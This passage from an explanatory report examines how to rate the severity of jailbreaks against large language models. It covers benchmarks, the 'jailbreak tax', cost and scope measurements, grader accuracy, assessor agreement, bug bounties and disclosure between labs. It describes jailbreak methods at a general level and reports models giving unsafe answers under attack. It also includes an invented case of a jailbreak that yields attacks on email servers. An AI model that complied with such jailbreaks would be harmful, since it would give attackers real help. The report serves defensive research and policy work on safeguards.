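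The first full version followed in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested eight open-weight models, this time naming them, with 264 requests and 11 techniques that counted towards the results. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. This gap is smaller than in version 0.5, but the models, requests, techniques and judge had all changed, so it doesn't show that models have become safer. The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 result.

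Attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers most for the types of requests that models refused most reliably in plain form. The rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons of mass harm. The rate for sexual content, which was the highest without an attack, fell slightly from 20.31% to 17.67%.

Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked than when not. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was among them, although FAR.AI had found that low-skill attacks got past its safeguards at least 98% of the time. Both results can be correct because FAR.AI was looking for attacks that worked, while MLCommons averaged over a set of attacks, some of them several years old. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may also fail to understand a disguised request, or recognise the disguise and refuse.

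The results are also uncertain because the judge's error rate in the benchmark is hard to know. When Maple and colleagues compared the judge with human reviewers on a separate set of answers, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It can't have made that mistake as often in the benchmark, or it would have marked at least 37.9% of all answers unsafe, about twice the share it marked unsafe under attack. The comparison set probably contained more borderline answers.

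Version 1.0 scores each answer from 0 to 2 for "enablement", which is close to capability gain. Background or common knowledge gets a 1, and specific information that materially helps someone do harm gets a 2. Only a 2 makes the answer unsafe on this measure, so a textbook account of an old attack would pass.

For most subjects, an answer also counts as unsafe if it treats the harmful act as acceptable, even if it contains nothing useful. The published rates combine both kinds of unsafe answer, so a model that approves of a crime but gives no practical help can look as bad as one that explains how to commit it. A separate figure for enablement would be more useful to people rating severity. It would still not measure capability gain as Anthropic defines it, because the comparison is with common knowledge rather than with the tools and other AI models an attacker could use.

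## How reliably can a jailbreak's severity be measured?

Testers can measure fairly well how often a jailbreak works and on how many kinds of request. Measuring how much an attacker gains from the answers is much harder, and that gain matters most to a severity rating. Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor Anthropic appears to have published a test of whether separate assessors using its scale give a jailbreak the same rating.

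### Does a jailbroken model keep its abilities?

A model that complies with a dangerous request may still answer it badly. Testers often can't tell, because judging an answer about weapons takes an expert and there is rarely a reference answer to compare it with. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making harmless subjects forbidden. They took mathematics problems and multiple-choice biology questions with known answers, and got models to refuse them in three ways:

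- They gave the model a standing instruction not to answer questions on the subject.
- They trained the model further on examples of refusals.
- They reworded mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which set off the model's existing safeguards but left the arithmetic unchanged.

Strange wording might confuse a model even without a jailbreak. To rule this out, Nikolić and colleagues also rewrote the bomb problems to be about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those the model still solved in this form.

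They then used eight jailbreaks to get the answers back. If *B* is the original model's accuracy and *J* is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it agreed to answer, the jailbreak tax is

(*B* − *J*) / *B*

The largest loss of accuracy was 92%. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under one jailbreak it lost 91% of that accuracy and solved only about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced its accuracy, which shows that teaching the model to refuse had not damaged its mathematical ability.

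How often a jailbreak got an answer did not predict how good the answers were. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks got past the safeguards more than 99% of the time, yet accuracy fell by as much as 26%. A rating based only on whether the model complied could therefore give the same severity level to a jailbreak that produces expert work and one that produces mostly errors. Errors may matter less in cybersecurity than in biology, because an attacker can run code, see that it fails and ask again. But each retry takes time and some skill, and gives the developer another chance to notice the attack.

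Newer models seem to lose much less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been attacking real safeguards. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as long as it could, lost 7.7%. Under the strongest attack, Opus 4.6 lost only 2%.

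Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size when they compared small and large Llama models. Zhu and colleagues' later result is probably the better guide to current systems, because it covers newer models and more jailbreaks. It also runs against the interests of Anthropic, their employer. They advise developers not to assume, when arguing that a model is safe to release, that jailbreaks will make it less capable.

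The loss may not be small for cyberattacks. Zhu and colleagues tested models on science questions, mainly in biology, and found that jailbreaks harmed reasoning more than recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary experiment with a task that took many steps, a subset of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. Breaking into a network also takes many steps, so it is more like that task than a multiple-choice test.

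An assessor should therefore measure the loss for each jailbreak on tasks like those an attacker would attempt. A developer can do this by giving its model a set of practice break-ins with and without the jailbreak. The test requires a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which outside researchers usually lack. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to these versions, and suggest cybersecurity as a field where testers can check harmful work reliably.

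### What could the attacker do already?

Capability gain compares a jailbroken model with whatever else an attacker could use. The jailbreak tax compares it only with the same model before the jailbreak, so even a perfect measurement of the tax would not establish the capability gain. Nikolić and colleagues treat these as separate questions and answer only the one about the tax, noting that it is often unclear whether an internet search would have served the attacker as well.

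The most direct way to measure a jailbreak's severity would be a controlled trial. Researchers would give one group of people the jailbroken model and another group only ordinary tools, then compare how far each got with the same practice attack. The trial could take weeks and many volunteers, and the result would apply only to people with similar skills. A developer deciding how to respond to a new report can't wait that long. It is more likely to run the same task on a few other models, as Anthropic did in June, and that result depends on which models and tasks it picks.

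The available tools also change while the assessor is working. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June and its successor, Grok 4.5, two weeks later. With an expert choosing the attacks, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found ten jailbreaks that worked reliably on Grok 4.3 for biological threats and none on Grok 4.5, according to their technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*. In the other four subjects they tested, including cyberattacks, they found about as many as before or more. The baseline therefore moved in different directions for different subjects.

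FAR.AI's own methods show how hard it is to say what attackers "already have". Timm and colleagues wrote the first drafts of their test requests with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the open-weight model whose safeguards had failed almost completely in *Security Stress Test*. They used it partly because they needed a model that would cooperate. They also used its answers to build the guides for marking other models' answers.

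A baseline that left out jailbroken models would therefore omit a tool that attackers can easily get. With them included, many of FAR.AI's successful jailbreaks might show little capability gain, because the marking guides give credit for information that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already supplied. More testing can't determine which baseline to use.

### Scope and the cost of finding a jailbreak

Scope is easier to measure, because a tester can try one technique on many requests and count the successes. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A technique that works only on cyber requests can therefore count as universal.

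They built 1,500 techniques from mostly public material, 1,000 by random combination and 500 by asking an experienced tester to choose the combinations. Running every technique on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages:

1. Each technique faced eight requests per subject and needed to succeed on four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in each subject where they had passed, and needed to succeed on half.
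3. The remaining techniques faced the full set of 72 requests per subject and needed to succeed on 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

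The difference between the models is far too large to be explained by sampling error, but the score for a single technique is less precise. If a technique succeeds on 54 of 72 requests, its measured success rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Testing it on another 72 requests of the same kind could easily give a rate below the threshold. A severity scale with sharp steps for scope would have the same problem at every step, so assessors should report the success rate as well as the score.

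The requests also have to represent what attackers want. Gleave and his co-authors argue that a narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous in a high-risk field, and no count of successful requests would show this.

FAR.AI's dollar figures look more exact than they are. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is an average, found by dividing what FAR.AI spent on testing the model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and has to check that it is reliable before depending on it. For this case, Timm and colleagues use a different estimate, which is roughly

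cost = price per attempt × attempts per technique × techniques tried × allowance for near-duplicates

The last term accounts for near-duplicates, because ten slight variations on one idea amount to a single weakness. An attacker searching at random is less likely to find that idea than to find at least one of ten unrelated ideas, so the search takes more effort on average when the jailbreaks are near-duplicates.

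Estimates of a jailbreak's cost can vary greatly with the method used. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, the average cost was $24, but the estimate was $206 for an attacker who quickly screens each technique and then confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests, and $954 for one who skips the screening. The highest figure is about 40 times the lowest, though all three describe the same safeguards. The models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried, so the method is much better for comparing models than for estimating the cost of jailbreaking a particular one.

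The figure of more than $14,000 for the strongest models is a statistical minimum, because nobody found a jailbreak whose cost could be measured. If 1,000 random techniques all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 such techniques work. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then expect to try at least 333 before finding one that works. Timm and colleagues convert a limit of this kind into dollars, and report the same minimum of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five subjects, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. The true costs could differ widely, and a longer search that found nothing would raise the minimum even if the safeguards stayed the same.

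The limit also applies only to attackers who search the same way. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can work better against strong safeguards but cost more to run. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with either method, although the UK AI Security Institute had found one in April. Gleave and his co-authors also mention a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

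Dollars are still a useful unit because a reader can compare $58 with an ordinary criminal's budget, which is harder to do with a score of 3 out of 4. But FAR.AI's estimate covers only the price of using the model, not the cost of building the testing tools, the attacker's time or the accounts a developer might close. If a company halved what it charges for its model, the estimate would also halve, even if the safeguards were just as strong. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not a market price.

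An alternative is to measure hours of expert work. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Hours include the human effort that FAR.AI's dollar figures omit, but they depend on who does the work, and another team might need half or twice as long. An assessor could record the time and money spent, along with the skills and tools of the people searching.

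Both units mainly measure ease of discovery rather than ease of deployment. A jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find may cost a few cents to copy. FAR.AI's success rates are better evidence of ease of deployment, because a technique that works on three requests out of four needs few retries. A tester could measure ease of deployment more fully by giving the written technique to people of different skill levels and recording how many complete a practice attack. That would also show whether a beginner can use the model's answers, which FAR.AI did not test.

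### What yes-or-no grading misses

Every success rate depends on how testers define success. Many tests score each response as a yes or no, often based on whether the model refused. New measures, such as the December 2026 index from Artificial Analysis, are still based on refusals. Counting refusals is a reasonable way to compare safeguards, but a severity rating needs to distinguish a vague answer from a useful one.

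*JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that common automatic graders gave credit too easily. Some checked for phrases such as "Sure, here is", and others rewarded a willing tone. Graders that scored an answer as a whole could mistake a neat list of empty steps for real instructions, or miss a short useful passage among long warnings.

JADES, their alternative, breaks a harmful request into up to five smaller, weighted questions. It removes irrelevant sentences from the answer, scores what remains on each question from 0 to 1, and adds up the weighted scores. In one example, a model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a list of baking ingredients and vague remarks about assembly. The answer scored 0 on materials (weight 0.35), 0.25 on assembly steps (weight 0.45), and 0 on the remaining question (weight 0.20). The total was 0.1125, below the 0.25 needed for even a partial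 success.

Chu and colleagues had three people label each of 400 answers as failed, partly successful or successful. When partial and full successes counted together, JADES matched the human verdict 98.5% of the time, while none of the five older methods reached 89%. With three categories, its agreement fell to 86.3%. JADES mostly erred by rating answers too low, marking 41% of the full successes as only partial. This suggests that separating a harmful answer from a useless one is much easier than grading how harmful it is. Anthropic's draft has five steps for capability gain alone, so assessors should expect more disagreement than in this test.

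A known attack that had succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo under an earlier benchmark succeeded 69% of the time under JADES's stricter grading. Among the attacks that worked often, no more than a quarter of the successes were complete. The models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and the results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that newer ones may give complete answers more often.

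A single set of questions may not suit every kind of harm. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *SceneJailEval* that factual accuracy matters in instructions for a violent crime but hardly matters in hate speech. Their system first sorts a request into one of 14 scenarios, then applies the criteria and weights that ten experts chose for that scenario. Its harm score covers how accurate and specific the answer is, how severe the consequences could be, and how many people they could affect. Jiang and colleagues adapted some of these questions from CVSS.

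On its developers' own data, the system scored 0.917 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. On one outside set of answers it scored 0.82, only slightly ahead of the best rival. Its harm scores ranked answers in nearly the same order as five security experts did, with a correlation of 0.94. But the experts were applying the system's own criteria, so their agreement shows that software can apply a rubric much as people do. It doesn't show whether a higher score means more harm in the world.

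FAR.AI combined several automatic checks, and Timm and colleagues published the error rates. On 600 answers labelled by humans, their grader flagged a jailbreak in 2.3% of the cases where there was none and missed 23.6% of the real ones. On cyber requests, it missed 11.4%. Their counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Timm and colleagues required answers to be specific and relevant, but did not check directly whether they were correct or how much they would help an attacker.

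All three groups built graders for single answers. Someone rating a jailbreak has to judge a whole technique, usually from a sample of its results. The graders can make that sample larger and its grading more consistent, but none of them compares an answer with what the attacker could have got elsewhere.

### Do assessors agree with one another?

People can agree well on whether an answer is a successful jailbreak. At FAR.AI, two people labelled the same 120 answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If half the answers were jailbreaks, a kappa of 0.80 would mean they gave the same label 90% of the time. The three people who labelled each answer for JADES agreed about equally well on a similar measure.

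These labellers had advantages that people rating severity may lack. FAR.AI's team worked in one organisation, practised on ten shared examples, discussed their differences and rewrote the instructions before they began. Even so, when reviewers rechecked 84 answers that the software and a person had labelled differently, without knowing which label came from which, they overturned 18 of the human labels.

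Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tested CVSS with a much larger group that had not had this preparation. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, they asked 196 people who used CVSS in their work to score common kinds of software flaw. The participants had an average of 6.5 years' experience with CVSS, and each used version 3.1 to score four flaws from written descriptions.

The yes-or-no question about scope produced the least reliable answers. For each of the five flaws that Wunder and colleagues examined on this question, about 60% of people gave one answer and 40% the other. At that split, two people chosen at random would agree 52% of the time, barely better than chance. One participant said that asking ten people about scope would get you "10 coin tosses". People also had trouble with other questions, including whether an attack that reaches the victim through a downloaded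 file comes from the network or from the victim's own computer.

Participants were also inconsistent with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% changed the severity band of at least one. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 were in a different band from the original.

Scorers probably disagree less in everyday CVSS scoring than in these results, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions that experts had called difficult. Two of the four flaws they repeated were also borderline cases that some participants did not consider vulnerabilities. But a new scale will have difficult questions too, such as which baseline to use for capability gain.

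Small disagreements can also add up across categories. If two assessors had an 80% chance of agreeing on each of the four categories, independently of the others, they would give identical scores on all four only 41% of the time. Their totals might still fall in the same level, because some differences cancel out and others are too small to change the level. This is less likely under Anthropic's draft if they disagree about whether capability gain is zero.

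People in the CVSS study who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate, but about 30% of all participants had never read them. More experienced participants were no more accurate than others. Half of all assessments took five minutes or less. Wunder and colleagues recommend putting the guidance for difficult cases in one place and building it into the online calculator that most people use. The Forum could do the same from the start, with scored examples for each category.

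Some CVSS users also chose their answers to reach a score they already had in mind. One participant described choosing an answer they knew was wrong because it produced the low score that seemed right. An assessor who already has a view of a jailbreak's severity could do the same with any scale that adds up separate scores. Two assessors might then agree on the final level only because they shared an impression of the case, and their agreement would be little evidence that the scale is reliable.

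The Forum's planned test should compare the scores in each category as well as the final ratings. Assessors from inside and outside rival companies could separately score the same few dozen jailbreaks, including some close to the line between no capability gain and a small one. They could score part of the set again several months later, using the original baseline date, to separate changes in their judgement from changes in the tools available to attackers.

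## What would a rating change in how labs handle reported jailbreaks?

A lab can rate a jailbreak only after someone has reported it and the lab's staff have reproduced it. The staff then have to decide how fast to act, change the safeguards, test the change and choose whom to tell. A common scale would mainly affect how fast they decide to act and any dispute with the person who reported the jailbreak. It would do little for researchers who have nowhere to report a jailbreak, and it wouldn't make any jailbreak easier to fix.

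In an invented case, an independent researcher finds a technique that gets a leading model to discover unknown flaws in ordinary companies' email servers and write working attacks on them. The technique works in 30 of her 40 attempts, and she suspects it would also work on a second company's model.

### Sending the report

She first has to work out where to send it. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks, but their bounties focus on biological and other weapons. OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing programme in July and doubled the top reward. In the previous round, OpenAI asked for a single prompt that would get answers to five biology questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). A non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

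Anthropic's bounty is also by invitation. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a round on unreleased classifiers that guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a successor that began on 22 May 2025. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic added a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, describe the terms of this programme in their August 2026 essay on jailbreak disclosure.

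| Programme | Who can take part | Reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, universal jailbreaks on biology | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | $50,000, with smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | NDA |
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks on weapons | Researchers whom Anthropic invites; anyone may apply | Up to $25,000 in the early 2025 round | No disclosure without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
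| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No NDA; researchers may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers |

If the researcher's technique works on Fable 5, she can report it without signing anything, but she won't be paid. If it works on an OpenAI model, she has no obvious place to report it. OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty to the public in March, but it generally excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific fix. Requiring a specific fix could rule out a severe jailbreak that has no quick repair, even though an assessor could raise the level of such a jailbreak under Anthropic's draft.

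Other members of the Frontier Model Forum offer less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. They tried the alternatives inside Google's product, which were a thumbs-down button and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither had a place to describe a jailbreak method rather than a single bad answer, and neither guaranteed a response. Their essay doesn't cover reporting routes at Amazon or Microsoft.

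The bounties that pay for jailbreaks therefore cover subjects that the Forum's framework does not rate, and the one programme built for cyber jailbreaks was unpaid as of August. A common scale could still improve the reports. If labs asked on the submission form for a provisional score in each category, with a reason, a reviewer with a few hundred submissions could find the worrying ones sooner.

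A severity scale can't make labs read the reports they receive, though. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models and is not a Forum member. He attached redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one company. But a report like that would look serious without any scale, so the lack of one probably wasn't what prevented a fuller response.

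### Reproducing and rating it

The lab's staff next try the technique themselves, and they may fail even if the researcher's report is accurate. The lab may have updated a classifier since her tests, or her account may have different settings. If the staff succeed on 10 of 40 attempts and she succeeded on 30 of 40, they disagree about ease of deployment before anyone has discussed how dangerous the answers are. A common scale would help if it specified how many attempts both sides should make and on which version of the model.

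To qualify for OpenAI's public safety bounty, an attack that uses hidden text to take over a user's AI agent must work at least half the time. A fixed cutoff like this is easy to apply, but it suits jailbreaks less well because even an unreliable jailbreak can be worth using.

Sometimes a lab denies that there is anything to rate. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that soon after Fable 5 came out, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. That dispute is partly about definitions, which no severity scale can settle. But if the scale has a level for harmless findings, the lab can accept that someone got past a safeguard and give the finding the lowest rating. This is less insulting to the researcher than a denial, and it leaves a record that others can check.

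Labs already make rough severity judgements when they decide which jailbreak reports to accept. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. The second exclusion covers jailbreaks whose capability gain over a search engine is close to zero. The Forum's framework could replace such rules with a finer scale whose ratings other companies could interpret.

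A rating could also change what researchers are paid for. OpenAI's top biology reward goes to techniques that get the model to answer every question, so it mostly rewards scope. A researcher whose technique got an extremely good answer to just one question would depend on a discretionary award. If rewards followed published severity levels, a researcher could estimate her payment before starting work. She would also have a reason to argue for a higher level, and the lab would have a reason to resist because it pays the reward.

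### Deciding how fast to act

Suppose the lab confirms the email-server jailbreak and rates its severity as high. The rating should move it ahead of the week's minor reports, and the engineer who sets that order can cite the rating to a manager who wants something else done first. This is the framework's most direct use, and the lab can do it without agreement from anyone outside the company.

Anthropic proposed on 30 June to use severity scores in this way. It promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. The lab needs information from its own monitoring, as well as the four scores, to recognise such a case.

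Anthropic's promise also takes effect only "upon confirmation of severity". Anthropic could therefore respond late to a dangerous jailbreak that is hard to rate, particularly if staff are arguing about the baseline. It would be safer to act on a provisional rating and relax the measures if the final one is lower.

Labs won't always base their response to a jailbreak on its rating. While Fable 5 was under export controls, Anthropic built a new classifier for Amazon's finding even though it considered the finding minor. Pressure from a large customer or a front-page story could have a similar but smaller effect.

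No lab appears to have announced that it rates incoming reports with the Forum's framework. Anthropic has come closest, by saying it plans to use the earlier draft that it wrote with partners. Five companies praised the framework when it came out, but that commits them to much less than using it would. The lack of announcements is weak evidence of reluctance, since Version 1.0 was less than a month old at the start of December and the Forum was still collecting comments. Clearer signs of adoption would be a reporting form that has fields for the four scores, or safety documentation that lists the rating of each jailbreak found before a new model's release.

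### Why a repair is rarely a patch

Fixing a software flaw rarely takes away anything customers wanted, but a lab that retrains a classifier to stop a jailbreak will also block some harmless requests.

Those mistakes add up because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model receives 10 million harmless coding requests and 200 attempts to use the email-server technique each day. A new classifier stops 198 of the attempts but also blocks 0.2% of the harmless requests, which is 20,000 a day, or about 100 for every attack stopped. An engineer could loosen the classifier until it blocked only 2,000 harmless requests a day, but it might then miss half the attacks.

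A jailbreak's severity helps a lab decide whether blocking it justifies interrupting legitimate users. If the attacks would let a beginner into thousands of companies, interrupting 100 programmers for each attack stopped is a minor harm by comparison. If a free tool offers the same help, the lab annoys 20,000 people a day for no benefit. Without a rating, the harm to users is easier to see than the benefit, because blocked customers complain and nobody hears from the companies that were not attacked.

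Anthropic openly made this tradeoff in biology, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains. It expected strict classifiers to block many legitimate biology users, but accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic and the classifiers let it offer the model to everyone else.

People disagree about how long repairs must take. Google has argued that reporting programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both may be right, because a lab can often block a known technique and its close variants quickly, but the weakness that made the technique possible may last until the lab trains a new model, or longer.

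When a jailbreak can't be fixed quickly, the lab can still limit the damage by restricting the affected ability to vetted customers, watching accounts more closely, or sending the riskiest requests to a weaker model. In the worst case, it can withdraw the model. These measures also affect customers who did nothing wrong. A severe rating makes them easier to justify, but it doesn't show which of them would work.

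After the repair, the lab has to test whether the original technique still works, whether reworded versions do, and how many harmless requests the new safeguard blocks. Testing only the original technique can make a repair look much better than it is. Anthropic's success rate against Amazon's jailbreak, for example, covers only the technique in the report. For serious cases, Anthropic has promised to give government partners the new safeguards so they can run their own tests.

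Rating the jailbreak again after the repair would show how much the repair achieved. Suppose the new classifier cuts the success rate of the email-server technique from 75% to 2%. Ease of deployment falls sharply, because an attacker now needs dozens of tries. Capability gain stays the same, because in Anthropic's draft it measures what one successful attempt provides. The overall level might drop by only one step, or not at all. If a lab announced that the jailbreak was fixed, publishing both ratings would show that it was overstating its success.

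The result would be different if the repair also made the remaining answers worse. Anthropic says that in the few cases its new classifier misses, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. If so, capability gain also falls, possibly to zero.

### Telling the other labs

The researcher suspected that her technique would work on a second company's model. If both companies belong to the Forum, the first can warn the second through an agreement that all members signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes voluntary sharing, restricted to members, in three categories:

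- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, including jailbreaks and data poisoning
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them, including information about who is behind them
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

The email-server jailbreak belongs in the first category. If the lab's logs show a criminal group using it, that information belongs in the second, and evidence that the model can attack servers by itself belongs in the third. Before the agreement, the Forum had already helped notify researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published.

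In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, said the details of how the Forum's information-sharing agreement was implemented and used were unclear. The Forum gave some details in February 2026, when its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies next.

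The update doesn't give the number of jailbreaks members shared or how long they took to share them. The Forum's claim that sharing has improved its members' safeguards is plausible, because a company can test its own model the same day it receives a working jailbreak. But outsiders can't tell whether members share their most embarrassing findings or only the ones they have already fixed.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority, normally because a law requires one after a defined event. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it.

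The brief also lists nine ways members may use what they receive, all for safety and security. The second company could use the email-server jailbreak to test its model or train a classifier, but not to make its model better at attacking servers. This rule matters because a good jailbreak shows what a rival's model can do, and companies would share less if they expected competitors to gain an advantage.

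The brief and the Forum's other public descriptions of the agreement don't tie sharing to a severity level or set a deadline for it. They were all written before the framework existed, so members may add such a rule later. For example, a company could be required to tell other affected members within two days of receiving a credible report of a high-severity jailbreak. The period should start when the report arrives. If it started when the company finished its rating, the company could delay telling the others by not finishing.

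The Frontier Model Forum gives two reasons for caution about duties of this kind, though it is writing about reports to governments. Companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal obligation to report. Tight deadlines can also produce unreliable reports when they are set as if the cause were already known. Both points are reasonable, but the Forum's backers would be subject to the duties. A first notice could avoid the second problem by giving only the provisional scores and the date, with the explanation to follow.

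The brief also asks for definitions of reportable incidents that companies can apply consistently, with concrete thresholds. For jailbreaks, a severity level could serve as that threshold. The Forum doesn't propose this, and it is unlikely to run a reporting system itself. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop at the US standards agency, describes the Forum as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Anthropic has separately promised to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks, and a shared scale could make that term much more precise.

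A company that receives a warning can't simply copy the sender's rating, because its own model and classifiers are different. But it can use the sender's reasoning about which tasks the technique unlocked, how often it worked and which baseline to choose. Members would get more from sharing these details than from sharing severity levels.

### What the researcher can say in public

Security researchers traditionally kept a software flaw secret for a few months while the company repaired it, then published it. In the meantime, they could privately warn other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI labs have replaced this compromise with open-ended secrecy. Participants in Anthropic's weapons bounty may not reveal even resolved jailbreaks without the company's express consent. It is also unclear whether they may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, so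 the researcher in the invented case could be worse off under a paid programme than under the unpaid one for Fable 5.

Labs have a good reason for some of this secrecy, because a working prompt for a weapons jailbreak is dangerous while any affected model remains unrepaired. The essay accepts that NDAs should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but it objects to hiding everything else. A lab could safely publish that it had received a report of a high-severity cyber jailbreak in March and repaired it in April. With a common scale, readers could understand how serious the jailbreak was without seeing the technique.

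Besides objecting to secrecy, Gleave complains in the essay that many labs offer no way to report jailbreaks. He also objects that labs grade jailbreaks of their own models by private rubrics, so one company may treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another considers it minor. He adds that labs alone decide when to make repairs and don't guarantee that they will make any. His work testing models for developers makes his criticism more credible, though FAR.AI could benefit if labs relied more on outside testers.

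Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask each lab to take four steps now:

1. Limit NDAs, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and can tell governments and other affected labs.
2. Publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist to apply, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert. Overriding the expert should require approval from the lab's leadership and appear in published statistics.
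3. Keep reporting routes open all year, for both weapons and cyber jailbreaks.
4. Share jailbreak data with other labs regularly, and publish how much they use the Forum's channel.

The Forum's framework would meet much of the second request, at least for cyber jailbreaks, if labs used it to grade them. But a public rubric doesn't provide an appeal, so a researcher who disputed a rating would still have to argue with the lab that gave it. The other three requests concern contracts, staff and willingness to share, and a lab could adopt the whole framework without granting any of them.

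A common scale might make labs more reluctant to document their models' risks. The essay cites legal scholars' warning that companies may avoid such documentation because it could later help someone sue them for negligence. A dated, high severity rating would be this kind of record. If the lab then took two months to repair the jailbreak, a victim's lawyer would know to ask for the rating. Labs that feared this could lower their ratings or leave awkward reports unrated. A rule that protected prompt, honest ratings from being used in this way would reduce the fear, but it would also take evidence away from people harmed by a slow repair.

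In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports from anyone it had vetted, grade them by one standard, and notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Labs would have a limited period to fix the flaw before the researcher could publish, and would jointly fund the researcher's reward. The clearinghouse would also publish how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are, and how long each developer takes to fix them.

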